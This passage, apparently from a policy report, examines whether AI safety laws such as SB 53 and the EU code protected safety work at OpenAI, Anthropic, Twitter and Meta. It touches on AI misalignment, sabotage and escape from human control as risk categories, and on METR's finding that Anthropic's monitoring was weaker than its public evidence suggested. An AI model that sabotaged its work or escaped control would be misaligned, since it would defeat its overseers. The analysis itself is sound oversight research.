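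OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its story and apologised. Engadget said it now understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

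In both accounts, OpenAI still does the work, specialists lead it by subject, and Preparedness no longer has the head hired in February. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team. Evidence that they share staff, a budget and a testing plan would support OpenAI's account. If each specialist instead depends on a different department for people and computing power, the Financial Times's account is closer to the truth. Neither account gives the number of testers before and after the change.

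The distinction matters little to a regulator, because neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a separate testing team, but it could affect the quality of the work. Constantin points out that no single team now has the whole picture, although according to OpenAI, Jain does. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a month of laboratory trials on biological risks is more useful than a month of hacking tests. Jain makes that decision alongside everything else in OpenAI's safety organisation, and so might notice gaps between the subjects later than a dedicated head of testing would.

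In its reply, OpenAI also mentions no leader for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every full assessment under the EU code must cover. Someone else at the company may be responsible for it. In its May framework, OpenAI says that its approach to assessing this risk is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. A regulator looking for required work that OpenAI has neglected might do better to start with harmful manipulation than with the team's name.

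### Whether the law decided what survived

The table compares the four teams by the law in force when OpenAI closed or changed them and by the law today.

| Team | Main work | What happened | Law at the time | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling models smarter than people | Closed, May 2024 | None | Mostly not; the EU code supports some of it indirectly |
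| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AGI | Closed, October 2024 | AI Act passed, but its duties for these models not yet in force | No |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI systems in line with human values | Closed, February 2026 | EU and California duties in force | Mostly not |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Lost its dedicated head, July 2026; closure disputed | EU and California duties in force | Yes |

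The dates of OpenAI's team closures weaken the case that the law protected the safety work it required. OpenAI appears to have kept the required work and dropped the rest, but it closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness before it had any legal duty to test its models. Managers might have seen the AI Act coming and favoured work it would soon require, but none of the accounts of the closures suggests this. Only Mission Alignment closed while the laws were in force, and one team is too few to establish a pattern.

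Preparedness also survived for almost two years without a mandate, probably because OpenAI needed its reports to release models under its own rules. Suppose a new model brings in $200 million a month more than the one it replaces. If missing tests delay the release by a month, the company loses five times the yearly cost of the $40 million testing group in the earlier example. The group is worth so much to the company that it would keep the group with or without a law. Cutting a long-term research team would not delay releases in a comparable way.

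A company could change its own rules so that it no longer needed the reports. The laws now make that harder, and in a downturn they might preserve tests that OpenAI would otherwise drop. The events of 2023 to 2026 do not show whether they would, because OpenAI never had to choose between funding its tests and paying its staff.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI built the three closed teams around particular people, since each team ended around the time its leader left or changed jobs. Preparedness fits this explanation badly. It outlasted Mądry, Weng and Quiñonero Candela, and its work has continued since Scandinaro stopped leading it. Work that a company needs for each release can apparently survive the loss of its leader more easily than a research agenda can.

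OpenAI's changes of strategy affected more than safety. Campbell testified that she saw the company become less focused on research and more on commercial products. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that by the summer of 2026 the company was preparing for a share sale that could value it at $1 trillion. OpenAI had also eliminated its video generator, Sora. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left within the same month as its heads of ethics and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) says co-founder Greg Brockman wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

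This pressure resembles a downturn in one way, because managers were looking for work they could stop. But OpenAI was moving people to its main business and could afford to offer a safety executive more than half a million dollars. A company that has to cut its payroll may be unable to offer other jobs to the staff of a team it closes.

### One executive for research and safety

OpenAI changed who ran its safety work before the dispute over Preparedness. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Wired's Zeff. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Jain took over on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. By August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without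 "interim".

Glaese reports to Mark Chen, according to the newsletter writer aidatumpoint in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. This is weaker evidence than the memo, though the arrangement would be natural. The subject specialists therefore report to Jain, who reports to Glaese, who probably reports to Mark Chen. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

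The EU code's presumption of compliance depends partly on the company having a senior risk executive who does not also run research or product development. Glaese does not qualify, because the post combines research with safety, and neither does Mark Chen, who runs research. Jain might, since Jain is not reported to run any research outside safety. But the Future of Life Institute reads the code as calling for a member of the company's management body, and Jain, who reports to a vice-president, may not be senior enough. Jain would also be monitoring risks created by the organisation that Jain's own boss runs.

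OpenAI may have given the job to someone outside this chain, such as a risk or legal executive, and then the merger need not affect the presumption. News reports of the merger do not identify who has the job. OpenAI published its legal framework in May, before the merger. If the framework gave the job to a post that has since changed, OpenAI should have updated the framework and explained the change to the AI Office.

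If nobody at OpenAI meets the condition, the code still lets the company defend a different arrangement. OpenAI could point to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, but the group only makes recommendations.

The board's safety committee has more power. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by Kolter, that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. California and Delaware wrote this oversight into the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, so the company cannot remove it just by reorganising. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". But the code treats oversight by the board as a separate job from monitoring by an executive. The committee also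 depends on the safety teams for much of its evidence, so it may not notice if the tests become less thorough.

Mark Chen said the merger was a response to OpenAI training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said putting safety closer to research would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This could well improve safety, since researchers who learn about a model only shortly before its release have little time to change it.

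The same arrangement makes cuts easier, because a vice-president responsible for both fields can move chips or engineers from safety to research without persuading an independent safety executive. Resources could also move from research to safety, and Glaese's background in alignment makes that more plausible. In a downturn, though, the person deciding how much testing is enough would also be under pressure to release the next model. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the code lists "structural independence for objective risk assessment" among its examples of a healthy risk culture, and OpenAI would have to explain how it preserves that independence when safety and research share a boss.

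No regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the merger, and none of the AI Office's known questions to OpenAI is about who reports to whom. The code requires signatories to document who holds each of the four risk-management jobs, so the office could settle much of the uncertainty by asking OpenAI for that documentation.

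## Anthropic's safety policy and its separate compliance document

Anthropic makes its most ambitious safety promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which no law requires it to follow. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped an implied promise to stop developing or releasing models that it could not make acceptably safe. The change did not weaken anything that California's SB 53 requires, mainly because SB 53 never required such a promise. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators much closer access than any of the AI safety laws requires, and it could probably end that access without breaking those laws.

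### Two documents, one of them binding

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar policies. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply with the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new framework is for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

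SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework. Skipping a test promised only in the RSP would not breach that duty, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

| | Compliance framework | Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; AI that automates research |
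| Main contents | Capability tiers, safeguards, security of the weights, incident response | Planned safeguards, advice to the industry, public safety goals, risk reports, outside review |
| How Anthropic can change it | Publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days | Board approves the change after consulting a trust; Anthropic publishes it by the day it takes effect |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk, but the RSP includes work that the laws leave out. For example, Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments once its models can automate much of AI research.

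### What the February 2026 revision changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, includes protections against theft of the model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. More capable models would need a higher level, and the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

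Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains this commitment. Williams and Freund identify the main differences in their comparison, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Change | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Removed | The implied promise to pause; safeguards specified two levels ahead; nuclear, radiological and cyber risks; a duty to write a safety argument when models could replace junior researchers |
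| Weakened | Protecting the weights against attacks by states, now only a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Added | Risk reports every three to six months; a public list of safety goals; sabotage by AI as a risk category; promises to match competitors' safeguards in some circumstances |
| Kept | ASL-3 safeguards; an executive responsible for the policy; anonymous reporting by staff; a yearly outside review of procedures |

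Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The old policy also treated cyberattacks only as a risk under active assessment, never as a full category.

Anthropic dropped its duty to write a safety argument, which would have applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, just as that duty was becoming relevant. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into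 one. The timing looks convenient, although the new risk reports cover much of what the safety argument would have contained.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) said that its old policy had depended on other companies and governments following its example. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

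The company had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

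Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic was growing fast in February 2026 and did not say it was short of money. It said it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but that this might not be possible at higher levels. In a downturn, a company could make the same argument about safeguards it can afford today.

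### What critics and defenders said

Williams and Freund at first worried that the revision made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think the promise to pause was firm.

They became more positive after studying the policy in detail. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they had already thought it was unlikely to pause. They preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

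In one criticism, they suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A numerical minimum would be easy to check, and a company that later cut its safety staff below it could not claim to have kept its commitment.

Anthropic's promises to match competitors would protect little safety work in an industry-wide downturn. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but if every developer cut its safeguards, there would be fewer better ones to match. Its promise to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now does not depend on competitors, so it would be more useful to someone defending the budget for misuse filters.

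### Whether SB 53 stopped anything from falling

SB 53 does not require any of the safeguards that were removed or weakened. It does not specify when a developer must pause or how secure model weights must be.

The change in risk categories is more relevant to the law's requirements. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks from the RSP, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. If the RSP had been Anthropic's only framework, the company would have had to cover these risks elsewhere. Its compliance framework already covered them, and Anthropic cited that framework as part of how it meets the state laws when it announced the revision. SB 53 may therefore have kept these risks in a public document, though Anthropic would probably have continued testing for cyberattacks without the law.

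SB 53 would not have protected the promise to pause even if the RSP had been the binding document, because Anthropic could lawfully have amended it. The company published the new version and its reasons on the day the revision took effect. A law based on a framework that developers write themselves thus requires them to address certain subjects, but sets almost no minimum for what they promise to do about them.

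### Whether binding promises lead companies to promise less

Anthropic's two documents fit the prediction that companies promise less when a framework is binding. Anthropic put its more ambitious plans in the voluntary document, and OpenAI later divided its promises in a similar way. Anthropic also describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list it added in February, as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

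SB 53's fines are too small to explain much of this caution. Suppose a developer considers promising eight weeks of outside testing for each of three models a year, and sees a 20% chance that it will have to cut all three tests short. At one violation per model, the maximum penalty is $3 million. Even if the state always caught the violations, the expected fine would be $600,000 a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about five minutes. Bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably stronger reasons to write cautiously.

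The EU's fines are far larger, but its state-of-the-art standard makes it harder for a developer to avoid them by promising little. Developers would have the strongest incentive to promise less under a law that combined large fines with a standard they write themselves.

Fear of SB 53 is also a poor explanation for the February revision. Anthropic had separated the RSP from its legal framework two months earlier, so leaving the promise to pause in the RSP would not have made it enforceable as part of that framework. The company also added new voluntary promises, including the risk reports. Keeping a document outside the law may encourage a company to publish goals it could miss, but those goals are then easier to abandon when money runs short.

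### How much openness helps

When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic said SB 53 ensured that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". By that reasoning, if a developer weakened its framework, the public and regulators would see the change and could object.

Anthropic's record in 2026 gives this view some support. The company explained why it revised the policy, and Williams and Freund could compare the two versions in detail within weeks. Anthropic also clarified the policy in April in response to readers' comments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them.

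But Anthropic did not restore the promise to pause after the objections. In the April version, it says only that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

A company that publishes its safety documents also reveals little about its spending, because a list of changes to those documents would not show that it had cut the staff who maintain a safeguard. An outsider would need to see how the company works to detect such a cut.

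### Risk reports and evaluators inside the company

The risk reports give outsiders some of that information. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its evidence on misaligned models step by step, with sections on monitoring and on the weaknesses of its own argument. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report that gap unless serious harm followed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of these reports but now thinks they reveal much that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

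In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can still remove confidential information.

This goes beyond both the law and Anthropic's own policy. The RSP requires outside review only when a model could dramatically speed up research in a sensitive field and Anthropic has removed important information from the public risk report. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, and in February it said its models did not yet require a review. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in choosing its directors, the power to request a review.

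### What METR's reviews added

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

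The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

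An auditor under the Illinois law would check whether Anthropic had carried out the assessment it promised. Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the assessment justified its conclusion, a more useful question for judging a budget cut. If the risk is low because models cannot yet do great harm, it can rise as models improve unless safeguards and alignment research improve too. A cut that seemed harmless with the models of July 2026 could therefore be dangerous a year later.

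In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report after the review.

The greater access produced its first results in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is missing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, but readers have to rely on its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

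Better access does not solve every measurement problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Legislators would therefore find it hard to turn METR's work into a legal duty with a clear passing standard.

### What would keep this work going when money is short

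METR's work may be cheap enough for Anthropic to keep. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). If the new arrangement is also unpaid, ending it would save Anthropic little beyond staff time and the cost of providing secure access.

Anthropic may be more likely to end METR's access over embarrassing findings than to save money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A company trying to raise money in a bad year might not want a critical report. But expelling the evaluators would alarm investors and customers, so the reputation term in the cost inequality gives METR's access some protection.

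Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is a more obvious place to save money. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier AI. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford that now, but it is five times the cost of the invented testing group, and Anthropic could abandon an investment it only expects to make more easily than one the law requires.

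Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for this work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so it has a commercial relationship to protect. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on one developer. If developers paid several years in advance, the fund could also survive a downturn that hit all of them.

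The law gives the risk reports some indirect support. Williams and Freund think the reports' contents broadly match the summaries that SB 53 requires and the reports that developers send the AI Office. Anthropic would therefore have to do much of the analysis even if it stopped publishing the risk reports, so stopping would mainly save the cost of writing and reviewing them. The public would lose more, because the summaries sent to California are confidential. Without changing its policy, Anthropic could also save money by publishing every six months instead of every three.

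The safety goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are more exposed to cost cuts. Anthropic says it created the Roadmap partly to protect work that is hard to "prioritize and resource" when it conflicts with commercial priorities. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals, including the launch of experimental security projects. The company says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them, but its managers could still decide in a downturn that a project was no longer worth the money.

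Anthropic could strengthen these promises by moving them into its compliance framework. If it promised in the framework to give METR a certain level of access until the end of 2028, it would have to amend the framework before ending that access early. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It could probably keep that pledge by working with a smaller team that had much less access.

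## Twitter and Meta: staff cuts under privacy and safety orders

A legal order requiring Twitter to run a privacy and security programme did not prevent it from dismissing about half its staff in November 2022. The executives responsible for the programme left within two weeks of a change of owner. The company, now called X, says it has since rebuilt the programme and that an outside assessor found it sound. No order protected Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and nothing obliged X to replace it. Meta was under a similar order and was not short of money when it began automating most of its product risk reviews in 2025. In both cases the required work continued or resumed, but the orders did little to protect the people who had done it.

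### What the 2022 order required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In 2011 it put Twitter under a 20-year order after hackers got into the company's systems. Twitter had to run a security programme, have an outsider assess it every two years, and stop misleading users about how it protected their data.

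The FTC later alleged that Twitter had broken this order. Between 2014 and 2019, more than 140 million users gave the company phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, and Twitter also used this information to target advertising. (X now disputes the allegation, citing a California appeals court that found the company's privacy policy had disclosed this use.) In May 2022, Twitter agreed to a $150 million penalty and a new 20-year order.

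The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave Twitter 180 days to set up a comprehensive privacy and security programme. The company had to describe the programme in writing, put a qualified employee in charge, report on it to the board every quarter and reassess the risks at least once a year. It had to check its networks for weaknesses every four months and have testers try to break into them every year.

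The order also requires the company to assess the risks before it launches or changes any product that handles personal data. If the product poses no material risk, a written explanation is enough. Otherwise the company must write a privacy review covering 14 points, including any safeguards it decided not to use and why.

An outside assessor examines the whole programme after the first year and then every two years. The company proposes the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice. The assessor must judge whether the safeguards work and cannot rely mainly on what management says, so this check is more demanding than Illinois's audits of AI developers. The FTC can also demand documents within 14 days and question staff under oath without asking a court first.

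The order sets no minimum staff or budget, and it does not prohibit the company from dismantling a privacy team. It does require the company to keep a record of everyone who works on anything the order covers, including the reason for each dismissal. An investigator could use those records to reconstruct how the company had dismantled a team.

### The layoffs and the privacy programme

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. By the end of the next week he had dismissed almost half the workforce, about 3,700 people, The Quint reported. He said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

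The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and the chief privacy officer a day later. These dates come from X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which the company asks the FTC to end the order. An auditor at Ernst & Young (EY), then the company's outside assessor, testified that the entire internal audit team was also gone. The 180 days ran out on 22 November, so Twitter lost these people less than two weeks before the programme had to be in place.

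The cost inequality suggests that Twitter should have protected this work. X says the order has cost it nearly $17 million in four years, or about $4.25 million a year. Musk said the company was losing roughly that much each day. Twitter had just agreed to pay $150 million for allegedly breaking the previous order, and a 3% yearly chance of another penalty that size would have justified the expense. The $17 million probably leaves out much of the programme's ordinary staff cost, but even the full cost would have been small compared with the company's losses.

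The inequality assumes that someone weighs each function before cutting it. A new owner who dismisses half a company's staff in a week has little time to do that. An AI developer that suddenly lost its funding might make cuts the same way, and a penalty would then affect its decisions only after the staff had left.

Axios' *DOJ* (2023) reports that several people on the security and privacy teams quit because they feared being asked to break the agreement with the FTC. The order may have added to that fear, since it requires the company to file a compliance report under penalty of perjury and a senior manager to certify compliance every year. Such legal duties make safety jobs more uncomfortable just when a company is cutting corners, and they cannot stop specialists from resigning.

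The takeover also weakened an internal check. The order requires quarterly reports to the board, but after the sale Musk was the only director, so the reports would have gone to the person who had ordered the cuts. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because anonymous reports from safety staff go to the developer's own officers and directors.

The government described "a chaotic environment" at Twitter in a September 2023 court filing that drew on testimony from five former employees, according to Quartz. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, testified that layoffs and other cost-cutting had impaired the technical side of the company's compliance, Axios reported. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the filing showed that Twitter had abandoned security controls and changed products "with no attention paid to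 user privacy" (EPIC's *Quartz* (2023)). If he is right, Twitter was skipping the product reviews that the order required.

This is one side's case in a legal dispute. Government lawyers were opposing X's July 2023 request to be released from the order and called the request "meritless", Newsday reported. X accused the FTC of bias. EY's auditor testified that he felt the agency "was trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". EY resigned in early 2023, so X had to find a new assessor during the first year of the programme.

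### Whether the order slowed or reversed the cuts

The order did not slow the layoffs, but it gave the FTC a quick way to investigate them. By March 2023 the agency was looking into the mass layoffs, according to Fortune (2023). By the middle of that year X had answered more than 200 demands for information and handed over more than 22,000 documents. By contrast, none of the EU AI Office's publicly known questions to AI developers is about staff cuts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU AI Office, because the FTC was supervising one company with a record of alleged violations, and the layoffs were widely known.

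The best evidence that the programme recovered is a report by FTI Consulting, the assessor that replaced EY. X says FTI found that the company had "implemented and maintained" the required programme between May 2023 and May 2025, with no material breach. The report is confidential, and X quotes it in a document arguing for the company's release from the order. The period begins six months after the layoffs, so the findings don't show how bad things were in the winter of 2022. But the FTC had approved FTI, and FTI could not simply accept management's claims, so X probably had a working programme by 2025, run by new people.

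It is harder to tell how much of this recovery the order caused. X argues that the programme would continue without it, because privacy laws in the EU, India, Brazil and California require much the same work. If so, the order itself did little to lock the programme in, although legal duties as a whole may have done a good deal. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three senators who oppose the petition replied that the FTC should not take the company's word for this, and that independent oversight "is not an optional expense to be cut when it becomes inconvenient".

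X has tried twice to end the order. In its 2026 petition, it argues that the Twitter that accepted the order no longer exists, and that the order takes engineers away from building AI. It wants to be released by the end of 2026, before it has to prepare for the next assessment. The FTC planned to vote after public comments closed on 2 July (FTC (2026)). EPIC and 14 other civil society groups urged the agency to refuse (EPIC (2026)). MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that 12 states led by Iowa supported X.

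The argument about a new company matters for AI because a downturn would probably bring takeovers, and a buyer may feel no obligation to keep the previous owner's safety commitments. Twitter's order explicitly binds the company's successors, so Musk could not escape it by merging Twitter into X. A new owner could drop a voluntary safety policy.

The FTC is not publicly known to have penalised X for the layoffs. The order seems to have helped repair some of the damage from the layoffs, but nobody outside the company can measure well how much time this took.

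### The ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team studied whether the company's algorithms treated people fairly. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had launched the first competition of its kind to pay outsiders for finding bias in an algorithm, according to Gizmodo. Twitter cut the entire team in the November layoffs, VentureBeat reported. It also closed its human rights team, which had worked to protect people at risk in conflict areas.

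The 2022 order did not require either team's work, and the assessor reporting to the FTC would not check whether anyone still reviewed the algorithms for bias. The privacy programme also lost its leaders, but the order still required a written programme, product reviews and the assessor's report, so the company had to hire people to produce them.

Twitter can't have saved much by closing the ethics team. If the team had 20 people who each cost $300,000 a year (both figures are hypothetical), closing it saved $6 million a year, or a day and a half of Twitter's losses. So a company in crisis can cut optional research even when the savings are too small to affect its survival.

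The contrast fits the idea that mandates protect required work and leave optional research exposed to cuts. It is easier to interpret than the evidence from OpenAI because both cuts happened at one company in the same few weeks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the law. Privacy and security have commercial value, since a platform that cannot protect accounts will lose users. Musk also wanted less moderation of what people post, and might have closed the ethics team even if Twitter had been profitable.

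### X under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including their advertising and handling of harmful content. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the law. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine followed a two-year investigation.

The Commission found three breaches, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, from the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were, its public ad archive lacked information, and it kept researchers from using public data. None of these breaches concerns the number of people who moderate content or work on safety. The fine therefore did not penalise X's staff cuts, and it is not evidence that the Act slowed or reversed them.

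People outside X could see all three breaches. Anyone could buy a badge, and researchers knew when X had refused them data. Cuts to a safety team are harder to see and harder to link to a particular breach, both at X and at AI developers.

The case also gives a rough idea of how long enforcement takes, since the fine came three years after the layoffs. A fine that comes so late and could still be overturned is a weak deterrent. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan for fixing the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). But Cook and Chan report that X is still asking an EU court to annul the decision to fine it, with the US Justice Department's support.

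### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, then called Facebook, accepted a new FTC order in 2019 as part of a $5 billion privacy settlement. The order requires it to review the privacy risks of new and changed products. Two FTC commissioners, Wilson and Phillips (2022), wrote that the agency first imposed on Facebook the duty to run both a privacy and a security programme, then imposed the same duty on Twitter.

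In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) described internal documents about a change to Meta's reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify the risks and set requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them before launch. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments this way, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). NPR reported that the company was considering automating even its reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

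Meta said it was automating only "low risks" and would keep people involved in complex cases (The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta said the change was meant to handle a growing volume of governance work and had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

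One former employee told NPR that "engineers are not privacy experts", and a former executive warned that the new process created higher risks.

The effect on staff may be smaller than the 90% figure suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company does 1,000 reviews a year. Of these, 900 are simple and take two hours each (1,800 hours in total), and 100 are difficult and take 40 hours each (4,000 hours). Automating every simple review would cover 90% of the reviews but save only 31% of the work. If Meta used the saved time for the difficult cases, the reviews that matter most could improve.

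The system identifies difficult cases from the product team's answers, but the team wants to launch and may not notice a privacy problem in its own design. If the team describes a risky product as routine, the case may never reach a specialist. Human reviewers also rely on what product teams tell them, but they can ask questions that aren't on the form.

Meta's FTC order may do little to prevent this change. Twitter's order, which X says the FTC modelled on Facebook's, specifies what a privacy review must contain and requires senior people to take responsibility for decisions about data, but it does not require a person to write the review. If Meta's order works the same way, the company could still produce every required document with far fewer reviewers. An assessor could object that the automated reviews missed risks, but would need examples of such risks.

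European law may have had more effect, since Meta said it would keep a separate review process for products in the EU. This is the closest Meta's case comes to lock-in, although a separate process doesn't necessarily involve more people.

Meta cut 11,000 jobs, 13% of its workforce, in November 2022, but it was not short of money in 2025. The reasons it gave for automating the reviews were volume and efficiency. An AI developer under financial pressure would have a stronger reason to automate its capability tests, and the EU code allows this if the quality of testing does not fall.

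Meta has also resisted the FTC's enforcement of its order. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of having "repeatedly violated its privacy promises", according to a document quoted in X's petition. Meta disputes the agency's authority, and its lawyer told a federal judge that only the judge's court could oversee the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### What an order can fix

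Twitter's order goes into more detail than any of the AI safety laws, but it still leaves most decisions about staff to the company.

| Subject | What Twitter's order fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| People | A qualified employee in charge; one senior officer, or a team of up to five, responsible for decisions about data | How many people work for them, and on what budget |
| Product reviews | A written review of 14 points before launch, if the risk is material | Who or what does the review, and how long it takes |
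| Security tests | Checks for weaknesses every four months, attempted break-ins every year | How many testers to use |
| Outside assessment | Every two years, by an assessor the FTC approves | Which assessor to propose |
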